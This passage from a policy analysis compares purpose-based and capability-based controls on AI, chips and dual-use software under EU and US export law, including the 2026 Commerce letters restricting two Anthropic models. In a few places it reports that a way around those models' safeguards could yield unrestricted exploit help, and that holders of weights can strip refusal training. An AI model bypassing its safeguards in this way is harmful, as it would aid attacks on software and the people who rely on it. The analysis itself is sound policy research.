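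By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the European Parliament wanted duties for the underlying models whatever their use. The final law, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of tasks competently. The law now covers these models because of their generality, which would have excluded a system under the Slovenian draft.

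Providers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties, including testing for dangerous behaviour, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's specific characteristics make it less risky than its training compute suggests, but showing that the model is for everyday work would not be enough.

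In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission added a lower threshold for deciding which models are general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. But a model above that threshold is outside the chapter if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model that only transcribes speech. This exception is the chapter's closest parallel to the treatment of the vending machine, and it depends on what the model can do, not on how its provider describes it.

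The rules for general-purpose models took effect before most of the rules that depend on purpose. In a proposal to amend the Act, circulated by the Council of the EU, the Commission noted that the duties for general-purpose models already applied. The 2026 agreement would delay the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (DLA Piper, 2026). The member states' representatives confirmed the agreed text on 13 May (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

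The same agreement contains a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the ban applies to a provider if making such images is the system's intended purpose, but that there are other grounds too. If intended purpose were the only ground, the ban would cover an app sold for undressing people in photographs but miss a general image generator that did the same on request.

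Purpose still does much to determine how finished systems are classified. Even in a sensitive area such as recruitment, a system is generally not classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a standard format, and poses no significant risk. This exemption is similar to Note 4's supporting condition, but the provider must also document its assessment before selling the system and register the system, a duty that Parliament and the Council kept in a simpler form in 2026.

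Separate rules for models and systems also make it less clear which regulator should supervise a company that makes both. The 2026 agreement therefore revises how the EU's AI Office and national regulators divide that supervision, according to CADE's *EU negotiators agree targeted revisions to AI Act implementation timelines and obligations*.

### Gaming chips and data-centre chips

The United States has restricted exports of chips for advanced AI since October 2022, mainly to keep them from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the limits a year later because chips below the original limits were still useful for training AI with military applications. Chips for video games do much of the same arithmetic, so the wider limits would have covered some of them. To keep the control from covering more of these chips over time,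 BIS excluded chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, up to a performance ceiling.

BIS measures a chip in two ways. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so a small chip can be on the list if it is fast for its size.

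The eCFR, the US government's online copy of its regulations, contains the limits, under entry 3A090:

| Chip's performance | Designed or marketed for data centres | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | On the list | On the list, but a licence exception may apply |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | On the list | Not covered |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | On the list, but a licence exception may apply | Not covered |

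Nvidia's RTX 4090 shows how the ceiling works. By Nvidia's published figures, it can do about 330.3 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 330.3 × 8, or about 5,285. It is on the list even though Nvidia sells it for gaming computers. The slower RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,120 and an area of about 379 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 8.2. It would be on the list if Nvidia marketed it for data centres, but as a gaming chip it is not. Nvidia later brought out the RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700, which is about 11 per cent lower than the RTX 4090's and low enough to keep it off the list.

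Under the 2023 rule, a gaming chip above the ceiling could still go to China without an individual licence if the exporter notified BIS, waited up to 25 days for officials to review the sale and did not supply a military user. BIS called this an exception for "consumer-grade" chips. A powerful chip's purpose therefore affected the export procedure but no longer kept the chip off the list.

The exclusion depends on what the maker does, not the buyer. Nothing in the chip stops a customer from putting a thousand RTX 4080s in a warehouse and training a model on them. The ceiling limits how much computing power each chip adds, but it doesn't prevent this use either.

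The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a more familiar approach to machines that contain AI chips. A company asked whether a specialised appliance would count as a computer under the matching entry, 4A090. BIS answered that only general-purpose computers count, and gave network security appliances and DNA sequencing appliances as examples of machines that do not. This matches its treatment of laptops under the encryption rule.

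A chip's marketing is hard to check at the start of the supply chain. A foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design, may have to rely on its customer to say what a chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company that exports an advanced processor chip must now presume that the chip exceeds the main limits and that its designer made or marketed it for data centres.

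The company can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS has approved or authorised supplies performance figures, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and an eligible company packages it. A statement from the end user is not enough. When BIS could not trust a designer's statement of purpose, it relied on the designer's identity or the transistor count.

BIS tightened the presumption again on 19 November 2026. The new rule leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in certain countries or has a parent company there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Neither the law firm's list of main changes nor BIS's summary includes a change to the exclusion for gaming chips.

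The November rule also has a purpose test. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 2,270 RTX 4090s) to companies based in China or certain other countries. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, because they do not pose the same threat to national security. This exempts a specific use of powerful general-purpose chips rather than the chips themselves, so how well it works depends on how much the data centre knows about what its customers are running.

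BIS has also relaxed the chip controls on grounds other than purpose. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse applications to send some data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and began considering these applications case by case. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and checks on customers and remote users.

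### What "specially designed" means

Export lists often apply to items "specially designed" for a function. The US definition of that phrase, which took effect in October 2013, has two steps and is more complicated than the test of the designer's intentions that the phrase suggests.

In the first step, an item counts as specially designed if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the list entry. Parts and software for use with a listed item can also count. The second step releases some of these parts and programs, such as a component equivalent to one already used in an unlisted product, or a part or program developed as a general-purpose item with no particular product in mind. To rely on the general-purpose release, an exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design notes or marketing plans.

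This general-purpose release only affects whether an item counts as specially designed, and many entries, such as the one for machine tools, don't depend on that. This limits its use as a precedent for AI developers, who might otherwise prefer it to Note 4.

The phrase "specially designed" would also be a poor way to control a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the model's skill at attacking software came from general improvements. If so, nothing in its development was specific to that purpose, and a control that used the phrase would probably not cover it.

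### Software for breaking into computers

In 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control tools for breaking into computers. They were concerned about commercial spyware such as FinFisher, which its maker sold to governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. They controlled the systems and programs specially designed to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself.

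This arrangement was meant to cover the spyware seller's control panel while leaving researchers free to handle samples of malicious code. A critique on Just Security expressed doubt that the wording could do this, since countries would have to regulate tools like FinFisher without also regulating information about vulnerabilities, or even programs that update themselves automatically. Such programs also deliver outside instructions to a computer and change how it runs.

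The difficulty became obvious when BIS proposed its version of the control, which covered proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers (Federal Register, 2015). Companies that defend networks routinely do such research. A researcher in Texas might have needed a licence to discuss an unpublished exploit with a colleague in Berlin.

According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec, FireEye and other security companies argued that the definition also covered legitimate products, including some protective software, that hook into a computer and modify its code. They also argued that the control on technology would have covered exploits that researchers write to prove a flaw exists, and tools that search for flaws automatically. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal after receiving many critical comments.

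The term "specially designed" did not separate attackers' tools from defenders' tools because both often need the same design. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses, and a tester's tool has to evade detection to imitate an attacker well. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes Made to the Lists* gives both a malware toolkit for police and penetration-testing software as examples of controlled items. Its examples of uncontrolled items include open-source penetration-testing software, because anyone can get it, and reports that researchers submit for a reward.

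The United States went back to Wassenaar and negotiated three changes, which the states published in December 2017. A later BIS rule on govinfo, the government's document site, lists them:

- The control on tools now refers to "command and control", which describes more precisely how an operator directs malicious software on someone else's computer.
- The control on technology no longer applies when people exchange it for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
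- The control on tools has an exclusion for certain products that only provide software updates.

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. The exemption covers a researcher who sends an exploit, with notes on how to develop it, to the company whose program has the flaw, but not one who sells the same package to a broker who supplies spies. The exploit's design is identical in both cases, so the exemption depends on the purpose of the exchange.

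BIS adopted the revised control in 2021. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes a rule that restricts exports for malicious purposes and to certain countries and governments, while broadly allowing legitimate security work. The law firm also calls the rule complex, and BIS had to publish a long set of questions and answers. Some of the questions in Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) show how much exporters still had to work out, including whether every penetration-testing product counts as intrusion software and which list entry to put on a licence application when the product also contains encryption.

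These changes set no threshold for how powerful a tool could be. Apart from updaters, they also did little to release the tools themselves from control, and exporters of penetration-testing software still have to consider who will receive it. An exemption for conversations between a researcher and a software company can work because both know why they are talking. A similar exemption would be much harder to apply to an exported copy of an AI model's weights, because the developer cannot know how the recipient will later use the model.

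### Software for analysing satellite images

On 6 January 2020 BIS began to control software for training AI to analyse geospatial imagery. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), this was the first dual-use export control explicitly on a kind of AI software. The entry, 0D521, covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI often used to recognise images, for this purpose. It also mentioned point clouds, sets of coordinates that describe a surface.

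The purpose was only the beginning of the test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the software also had to do all of the following:

1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples;
2. adjust the positive examples to reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation;
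3. train the network to detect the object from the examples;
4. use the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern.

Software that met every condition needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and the only licence exception was for the US government. The control did not cover equipment that used such software or the know-how for writing it.

An intelligence agency could use a program like this to find missile launchers across thousands of satellite photographs. An engineer could build something similar with a general library for training neural networks, but the library would not be on the list because it was not specially designed for satellite images and would probably lack the required interface. A modern general-purpose model that can find vehicles in a photograph on request would presumably escape control for the same reasons. The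 entry covered only the specialised product, which was useful for industry but left determined buyers with alternatives.

The scope of even this narrow entry was unclear. Akin Gump pointed out that BIS had not defined "geospatial". The word might cover only images from satellites and surveillance aircraft, or also data from the laser sensors in cars and video from a phone that records its location. The firm also asked whether matching "rotational patterns" was a common feature of image recognition. If so, that condition did little to narrow the entry.

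The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could keep the control for one year and then extend it twice, provided that the United States asked the Wassenaar states to adopt it too. *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) made the second extension, to 6 January 2023, and explained that the Wassenaar states had not formally met in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not discussed the proposal sufficiently in 2021. Any further extension would have required a decision by the head of BIS, published in the *Federal Register*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) had explained when the control began that the software would become EAR99 if BIS neither extended the control nor moved the software to another entry.

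The control has almost certainly lapsed. The entry was still in the regulations in June 2026, but CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's copy both give its expiry date as 6 January 2023. CustomsMobile's copy shows no amendment after January 2022. The entry's presence is weak evidence that the control is still in force, because the same table still lists an epoxy for hiding electronic components from X-rays, whose expiry date passed in November 2016. An exporter who read only the description of the software could easily think it still needed a licence.

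The lapse is not evidence that the purpose test failed. The Wassenaar states had little chance to consider the proposal, and BIS has not published an assessment of how the control worked. The control lasted three years, a short time to discover whether exporters were redesigning their products to avoid one of the four conditions.

### Which tests needed a capability limit

| Rule | Evidence of purpose | Second limit | Is the second limit based on capability? |
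|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider's stated intention | Range of tasks and amount of training | Yes, though partly by proxy |
| AI chips | Design and marketing | Processing performance | Yes |
| Intrusion software | Special design | Reason for the exchange, and the recipient | No |
| Geospatial software | Special design | Four required functions | Yes |

The AI Act is the clearest case of a purpose test failing on general-purpose items. Its drafters first planned to regulate systems by purpose alone, then considered leaving general-purpose systems out, and ended up writing separate rules for them. Politics played a part, since ChatGPT became famous during the negotiations. But the Council had begun to change its position months before ChatGPT existed, because a system without a specific purpose could still end up in a high-risk use.

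BIS never tried the chip exclusion without a performance ceiling, so it is unknown what would have happened. BIS was unwilling to risk omitting the ceiling, and the later presumption for foundries suggests that it was right to be cautious about claims of purpose. The geospatial entry was never tested on general-purpose software, because its conditions excluded such software.

The control on intrusion software is the best evidence that a purpose test can survive without a capability limit. The Wassenaar states kept the "specially designed" test and amended the control to exempt particular activities. However, the tools were already specialised, and the dispute was about good and bad uses of one kind of product. Even so, the amendments took four years at Wassenaar and about four more in the United States. A general-purpose model also has both good and bad security uses, along with thousands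 of uses unrelated to security.

Capability limits also have faults. The EU's figure of 10^25 operations measures how much computation was used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A large model might be harmless, while a much smaller one trained on the right data might be very good at designing toxins. The chip limits are more precise because BIS is trying to restrict computing power and can calculate it from a data sheet, but no data sheet gives a comparable figure for how much a model would help someone attack a power station.

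## How US export rules have treated AI models

In January 2025 BIS added AI model weights to its control list. It had no direct measure of how dangerous a model was, so it used the amount of training computation instead. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by naming them in a letter. Neither control depended on a model's primary function.

### Entry 4E091

The entry, 4E091, took effect on 13 January 2025. It covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns in training, which means its weights. The count of operations included fine-tuning as well as the main training, but not data collection.

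BIS used a very simple network to show how to count. For each training example, the network needs two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training examples. The formula is also a fair approximation for large language models, whose training examples are tokens. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would have needed 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. With 40 trillion tokens, it would have needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations and would have been on the list.

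BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the threshold by having a large model write the training text for a smaller one. If more than ten per cent of the training operations used unpublished text from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the text. If that model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations that trained it.

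Two notes set out what the entry did not cover. The first excluded published weights. It also excluded models built on published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a figure from the second note, whichever was higher.

That figure was the computation needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by combined scores on widely used benchmarks. The second note exempted any unpublished model trained with less. As published models improved, the figure would have risen and the note would have exempted more unpublished models.

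Neither note mentioned a model's function. The hypothetical examples in this table assume that the best published model needed less than 2 × 10^26 operations:

| Model | Training operations | Weights | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 2 × 10^26 | Unpublished | Yes |
| The same chatbot | 2 × 10^26 | Published | No |
| Weather-forecasting model | 2 × 10^26 | Unpublished | Yes |
| Model for designing toxins | 10^23 | Unpublished | No |

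The weather model is the most like a vending machine, and its developer would have had a good claim to a primary-function exclusion, but that claim would have been irrelevant under 4E091. The entry did not cover the toxin model, even though that model's whole purpose was hazardous.

The second note has more in common with the encryption list's exclusion for computers with standard encryption. Both release an item from control because its capability is already easy to get.

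### Why BIS counted computation

BIS called training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. Researchers had found that performance depended largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used. Developers also set a computing budget before training began. BIS acknowledged that better measures might emerge and promised to consider them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 training operations. Models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

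BIS chose to control the weights because a model is useless without them and because anyone who has them can more easily remove the model's safeguards. A single leak could also give a terrorist group permanent access to everything the model can do.

BIS knew that most of what these models did was harmless. It cited writing text and helping with code as uses, and it expected benefits for health care and education. To allow for those benefits, it based its rules on who would receive the weights and whether they were published. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries could receive the weights under a licence exception if they met security conditions. For most other recipients, BIS would normally refuse a licence. It did not control published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being.

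### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS never enforced the entry, which was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The department called this a rescission, but the announcement did not repeal anything. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the audit office of Congress, notes that the department published two versions of the announcement. On the web page, the department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF, that it had "initiated" one. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process. In May 2026, a year after the announcement, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also decided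 that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress.

In its first attempt at formal repeal, BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The stated plan had been to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and write a simpler replacement.

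BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in its 19 November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the same rule restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips and adds new ones for five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention model weights. A repeal of the whole Diffusion Rule would have removed 4E091. That is the most likely outcome, but it is not certain because BIS had earlier planned to rescind only parts of the Diffusion Rule.

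### The letter of 12 June 2026

With 4E091 unenforced, the department used an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American firms that sell chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It does not publish them, and they often come before a wider public control.

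Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 12 June letter to Anthropic was much broader. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Entry 4E091 had not required a licence when a company based in the United States or a partner country gave its foreign employees access.

The concern was that the models could help attackers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Someone who used it might get unrestricted help finding unknown software flaws and writing exploits for them.

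The letter gave two legal grounds:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the regulations, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

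The second ground concerns the recipient's purpose rather than the item's. An official applying it asks whether a foreign intelligence service might use the item. The letter was broader, applying to a nurse in Portugal as much as to an officer in a Chinese intelligence service. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knew of no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person.

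Mayer Brown also questioned whether a model is "technology" under the Export Control Reform Act. The Act defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and the letter did not name the item for which Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was necessary. It is also disputed whether giving someone remote access to a model counts as an export. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power over such access.

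The law firm suggested a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to control the models' offensive abilities, not claiming authority over AI models in general. It added that BIS could clarify its position by identifying the technical parameters that concerned it and publishing a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, which it had used for software that analyses satellite images. Such an entry would probably set a capability test.

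Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the department for its criteria in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to these models, whether unrestricted open-weight models also had it, and whether officials had tested every model against the same standard. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process required by law for emerging technologies. None of their 12 questions was about the models' main purpose.

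### How the department lifted the order

The department eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". The letter also covered the partners' foreign employees, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The partners included major American companies and government agencies, according to Reddie (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick based the decision on the safeguards then in place, and that the department had also evaluated what it called "diversion risks".

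The second letter did not change the requirement for Fable 5. So for a few days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public still could not use Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safer for general release. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the return of both models to 1 July.

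Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer whose employees in Canada lost access to Fable 5 under the order, had already sued. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked a federal court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. The end of the restrictions may have left the court with little to decide. If so, the case would not settle whether the department can issue a similar order for another model.

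### What a primary-function exclusion would have done

If the EAR had contained a primary-function exclusion for AI models in June 2026, its effect on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have depended on how closely it followed the encryption rule. Under the same terms, both models would have stayed controlled as general-purpose items, like laptops. A broader exclusion might have released from control every model whose main function was not itself hazardous, including these two.

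Even the generous version might not have prevented the letter of 12 June. Products that Note 4 released were still subject to the EAR, and section 744.22(b) applies to all items subject to the EAR, including those not on the control list. BIS could in principle use it to stop the export of a vending machine if there was an unacceptable risk that a Russian military-intelligence service would get it. To be protected from another such letter, a developer would need a limit on that power as well as an exclusion from the list.

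A primary-function exclusion might have mattered more for the first legal ground, the interim control on an emerging technology. Such a control has to describe the technology, and Congress or BIS could write the exclusion into that description. The department would then have had to show that the models were mainly for something hazardous, or rely on the second ground alone.

A test of function would not have helped officials decide how to relax the order either. Fortune (2026) reports that the government had feared people could get around the models' safeguards. The remedies were better safeguards and a list of trusted users. The department's view of the risk changed within two weeks, although both models kept the same function.

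### Executive Order 14409 and the bills in Congress

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, the White House had published Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. According to Lawfare, the order calls for a voluntary framework in which the government gets access to the leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. The order seems to select models by how advanced they are. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is hard for outsiders to see where it draws the line.

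The first use of this arrangement did not depend on the model's purpose. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model, only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do and limited the release at the government's request. The company described this as a temporary step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process for future models. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

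The letters to Anthropic used an even simpler definition. They applied to "Covered Models", which were the two models the department had named. This definition is precise, but other developers can't use it to judge whether their own models might be covered next.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, reports that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

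These powers mostly concern how capable or dangerous a model is. A model's generality may matter indirectly, because the most advanced models are general-purpose. Under any of the bills, a developer might still argue that a model is mainly for harmless work, but an evaluation that found a serious hazard would be a strong rebuttal.

### The entry for breaking encryption

The encryption list already includes cryptanalysis, a capability that AI models have begun to show. In the January 2025 wording of entry 5A004, the first paragraph covers equipment "designed or modified to perform 'cryptanalytic functions'". BIS defines these as functions designed to defeat cryptographic mechanisms in order to obtain secret information, such as keys, passwords or the original text of a message. The second paragraph covers tools that bypass a device's access controls to copy its raw data, with exceptions for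 debuggers and for tools made only for "jail-breaking".

The primary-function tests do not apply to this entry, because they are part of 5A002.a. A maker of factory equipment can rely on them for the encryption that protects the equipment's control signals, but not for a code-breaking function in the same machine. The part of the list that most resembles a control on hazardous AI capabilities therefore has no primary-function exclusion that a rule for AI models could copy.

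In 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used digital forensics to explain the difference between using encryption and defeating it. Investigators use forensic software to examine a suspect's computer, and the software may encrypt the evidence it collects. BIS does not consider the software a cryptanalytic item if that is its only use of cryptography, but does if it can also crack passwords or otherwise recover data that the suspect encrypted. The classification mattered because the main licence exception for encryption did not allow exporters to send cryptanalytic items to government customers outside a group of favoured countries.

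The main purpose of both kinds of forensic software is to examine computers. Password cracking may be a minor feature that only helps with the examination, as a vending machine's encryption only helps to sell drinks, but BIS still classified the software by whether it performed cryptanalysis.

For AI, the distinction separates a chatbot that encrypts its connection to the user from a model that can recover someone else's keys. But the makers of forensic software presumably added password cracking on purpose, so the 2008 note did not have to cover tools that could defeat encryption without being designed to.

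### The discoveries of December 2026

That situation now seems to have arisen. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing models that it had not yet released, and each had discovered, independently of the other, that certain cryptographic methods used online were weaker than people had believed.

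These weaknesses come from the mathematical design of the methods, so a software update to one product would not remove them. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and the newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, were not affected. They did not name the vulnerable systems or publish their methods.

Anthropic had described earlier results of this kind in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a version of the widely used AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

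An exporter would have to consider the products of such research separately from the model. If an engineer turned one of the new weaknesses into a program that recovered secret keys, that program would be designed for cryptanalysis, and the software entry, 5D002, would cover it. An unpublished description of the method could come under 5E002, which covers the know-how for developing such programs, so a researcher might need a licence to send the description to a colleague abroad.

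The model is harder to classify. It may be able to find a weakness and write the program, but 5A004 applies to equipment that someone designed or modified to defeat encryption. The joint statement does not say whether either model had special training in cryptography, though it does say that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do. If those abilities came from general progress in mathematics and programming, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking skills did, the model would probably not meet 5A004's design requirement.

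BIS could try to avoid this result by relying on the software entry. One paragraph of 5D002 covers software "performing or simulating the functions of" equipment in 5A004, and does not mention what the software itself was designed to do. BIS has described AI models as software programs, so a model that recovered keys on request might fit. But the definition of cryptanalytic functions still refers to functions "designed to defeat" cryptography, and BIS put model weights in 4E091, an entry for technology, not software.

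BIS could also argue that a developer who discovers that a model can perform cryptanalysis, keeps that ability and sells access to the model has in effect designed a cryptanalytic product. This argument is somewhat persuasive if the company advertises the ability or trains the model further in it, since the entry also covers items "modified" for the purpose. Without such steps, the argument comes close to treating "designed to" as "able to". Damien Doligez used workstations to break a 40-bit key in 1995, but nobody would have classified those workstations as code-breaking equipment.

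A test based on design works well for ordinary tools because their makers usually choose what the tools can do. Forensic software can crack passwords because someone decided it should and wrote the code, so an official can learn what it does by asking what its maker built. The developer of an AI model chooses the training data and training tasks, but may learn only afterwards that the model can also attack a cipher. 5A004 might therefore cover a model trained on ciphers but miss one trained on general mathematics, even if both were equally able to break encryption.

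Safeguards could widen this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A developer that trains a model to refuse such requests can fairly say that it designed the model not to perform cryptanalysis. Anyone who obtained the weights might be able to undo that training, but the refusals would still be evidence that 5A004 does not cover the model.

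## Narrower exclusions for products, specialised models and less capable models

Neither the June 2026 letter to Anthropic nor the entry for code-breaking tools depended on an item's primary function. A government could still use a primary-function test more narrowly, to exempt certain products or weaker models from AI controls.

Suppose a government began with a very broad list, as encryption controls once did. The list covers every AI model with any ability to attack software or help make a biological weapon, and every product that uses such a model. Officials then look for an exclusion that would release the harmless items, and try it on six cases:

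1. A tutoring app for school mathematics sends pupils' questions to a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, on the developer's servers.
2. A factory robot stores a copy of the same model's weights, so that it can follow spoken instructions without an internet connection.
3. The developer offers the frontier model itself as a download.
4. A small general model can chat, translate and write simple programs, but in tests it gives an attacker little more help than a search engine.
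5. A protein-design model, which comes with its weights, proposes new proteins for use in medicines.
6. A foreign customer takes the small general model and fine-tunes it (trains it further on selected material) to test networks by breaking into them.

The three wordings below are illustrations written for this comparison, and no government has adopted them.

- **Product exclusion.** A finished product is released if its primary function is a single harmless application and people can use the model in it only for that application. It stays controlled if it contains the weights of a general-purpose model that would be controlled if exported separately.
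- **Capability limit.** An item is released if its primary function is not hazardous and its model, tested without safeguards, scores below a set limit for hazardous capability.
- **Absence test.** An item is released if the exporter shows that the recipient cannot get the hazardous capability from it, because the model lacks the capability or the exporter blocks it. A block that the recipient could remove does not count, and neither does a gap in the model's knowledge that the recipient could cheaply fill.

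| Case | Product exclusion | Capability limit | Absence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring app | Released | Controlled | Released if the blocks work |
| Factory robot | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Downloadable frontier model | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |
| Small general model | Controlled | Released | Probably released |
| Protein-design model | Released | Depends on what the limit measures | Controlled, on present evidence |
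| Small model fine-tuned for security testing | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled |

### The tutoring app

Of the six, the tutoring app is the most like a vending machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's encryption guidance lists software for academic instruction and online training among the products outside 5A002.a, and the product exclusion would likewise exclude the app. The capability limit would keep it on the list because it runs on a frontier model, whatever pupils use it for.

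President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was similarly strict about safeguards. Its main definition covered a dangerous model even if users received it with technical safeguards, according to LawAI's legal analysis *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. That makes sense for weights, since the recipient can retrain them, but less sense for the app, because pupils receive only answers and the developer can watch for misuse and repair a weak safeguard.

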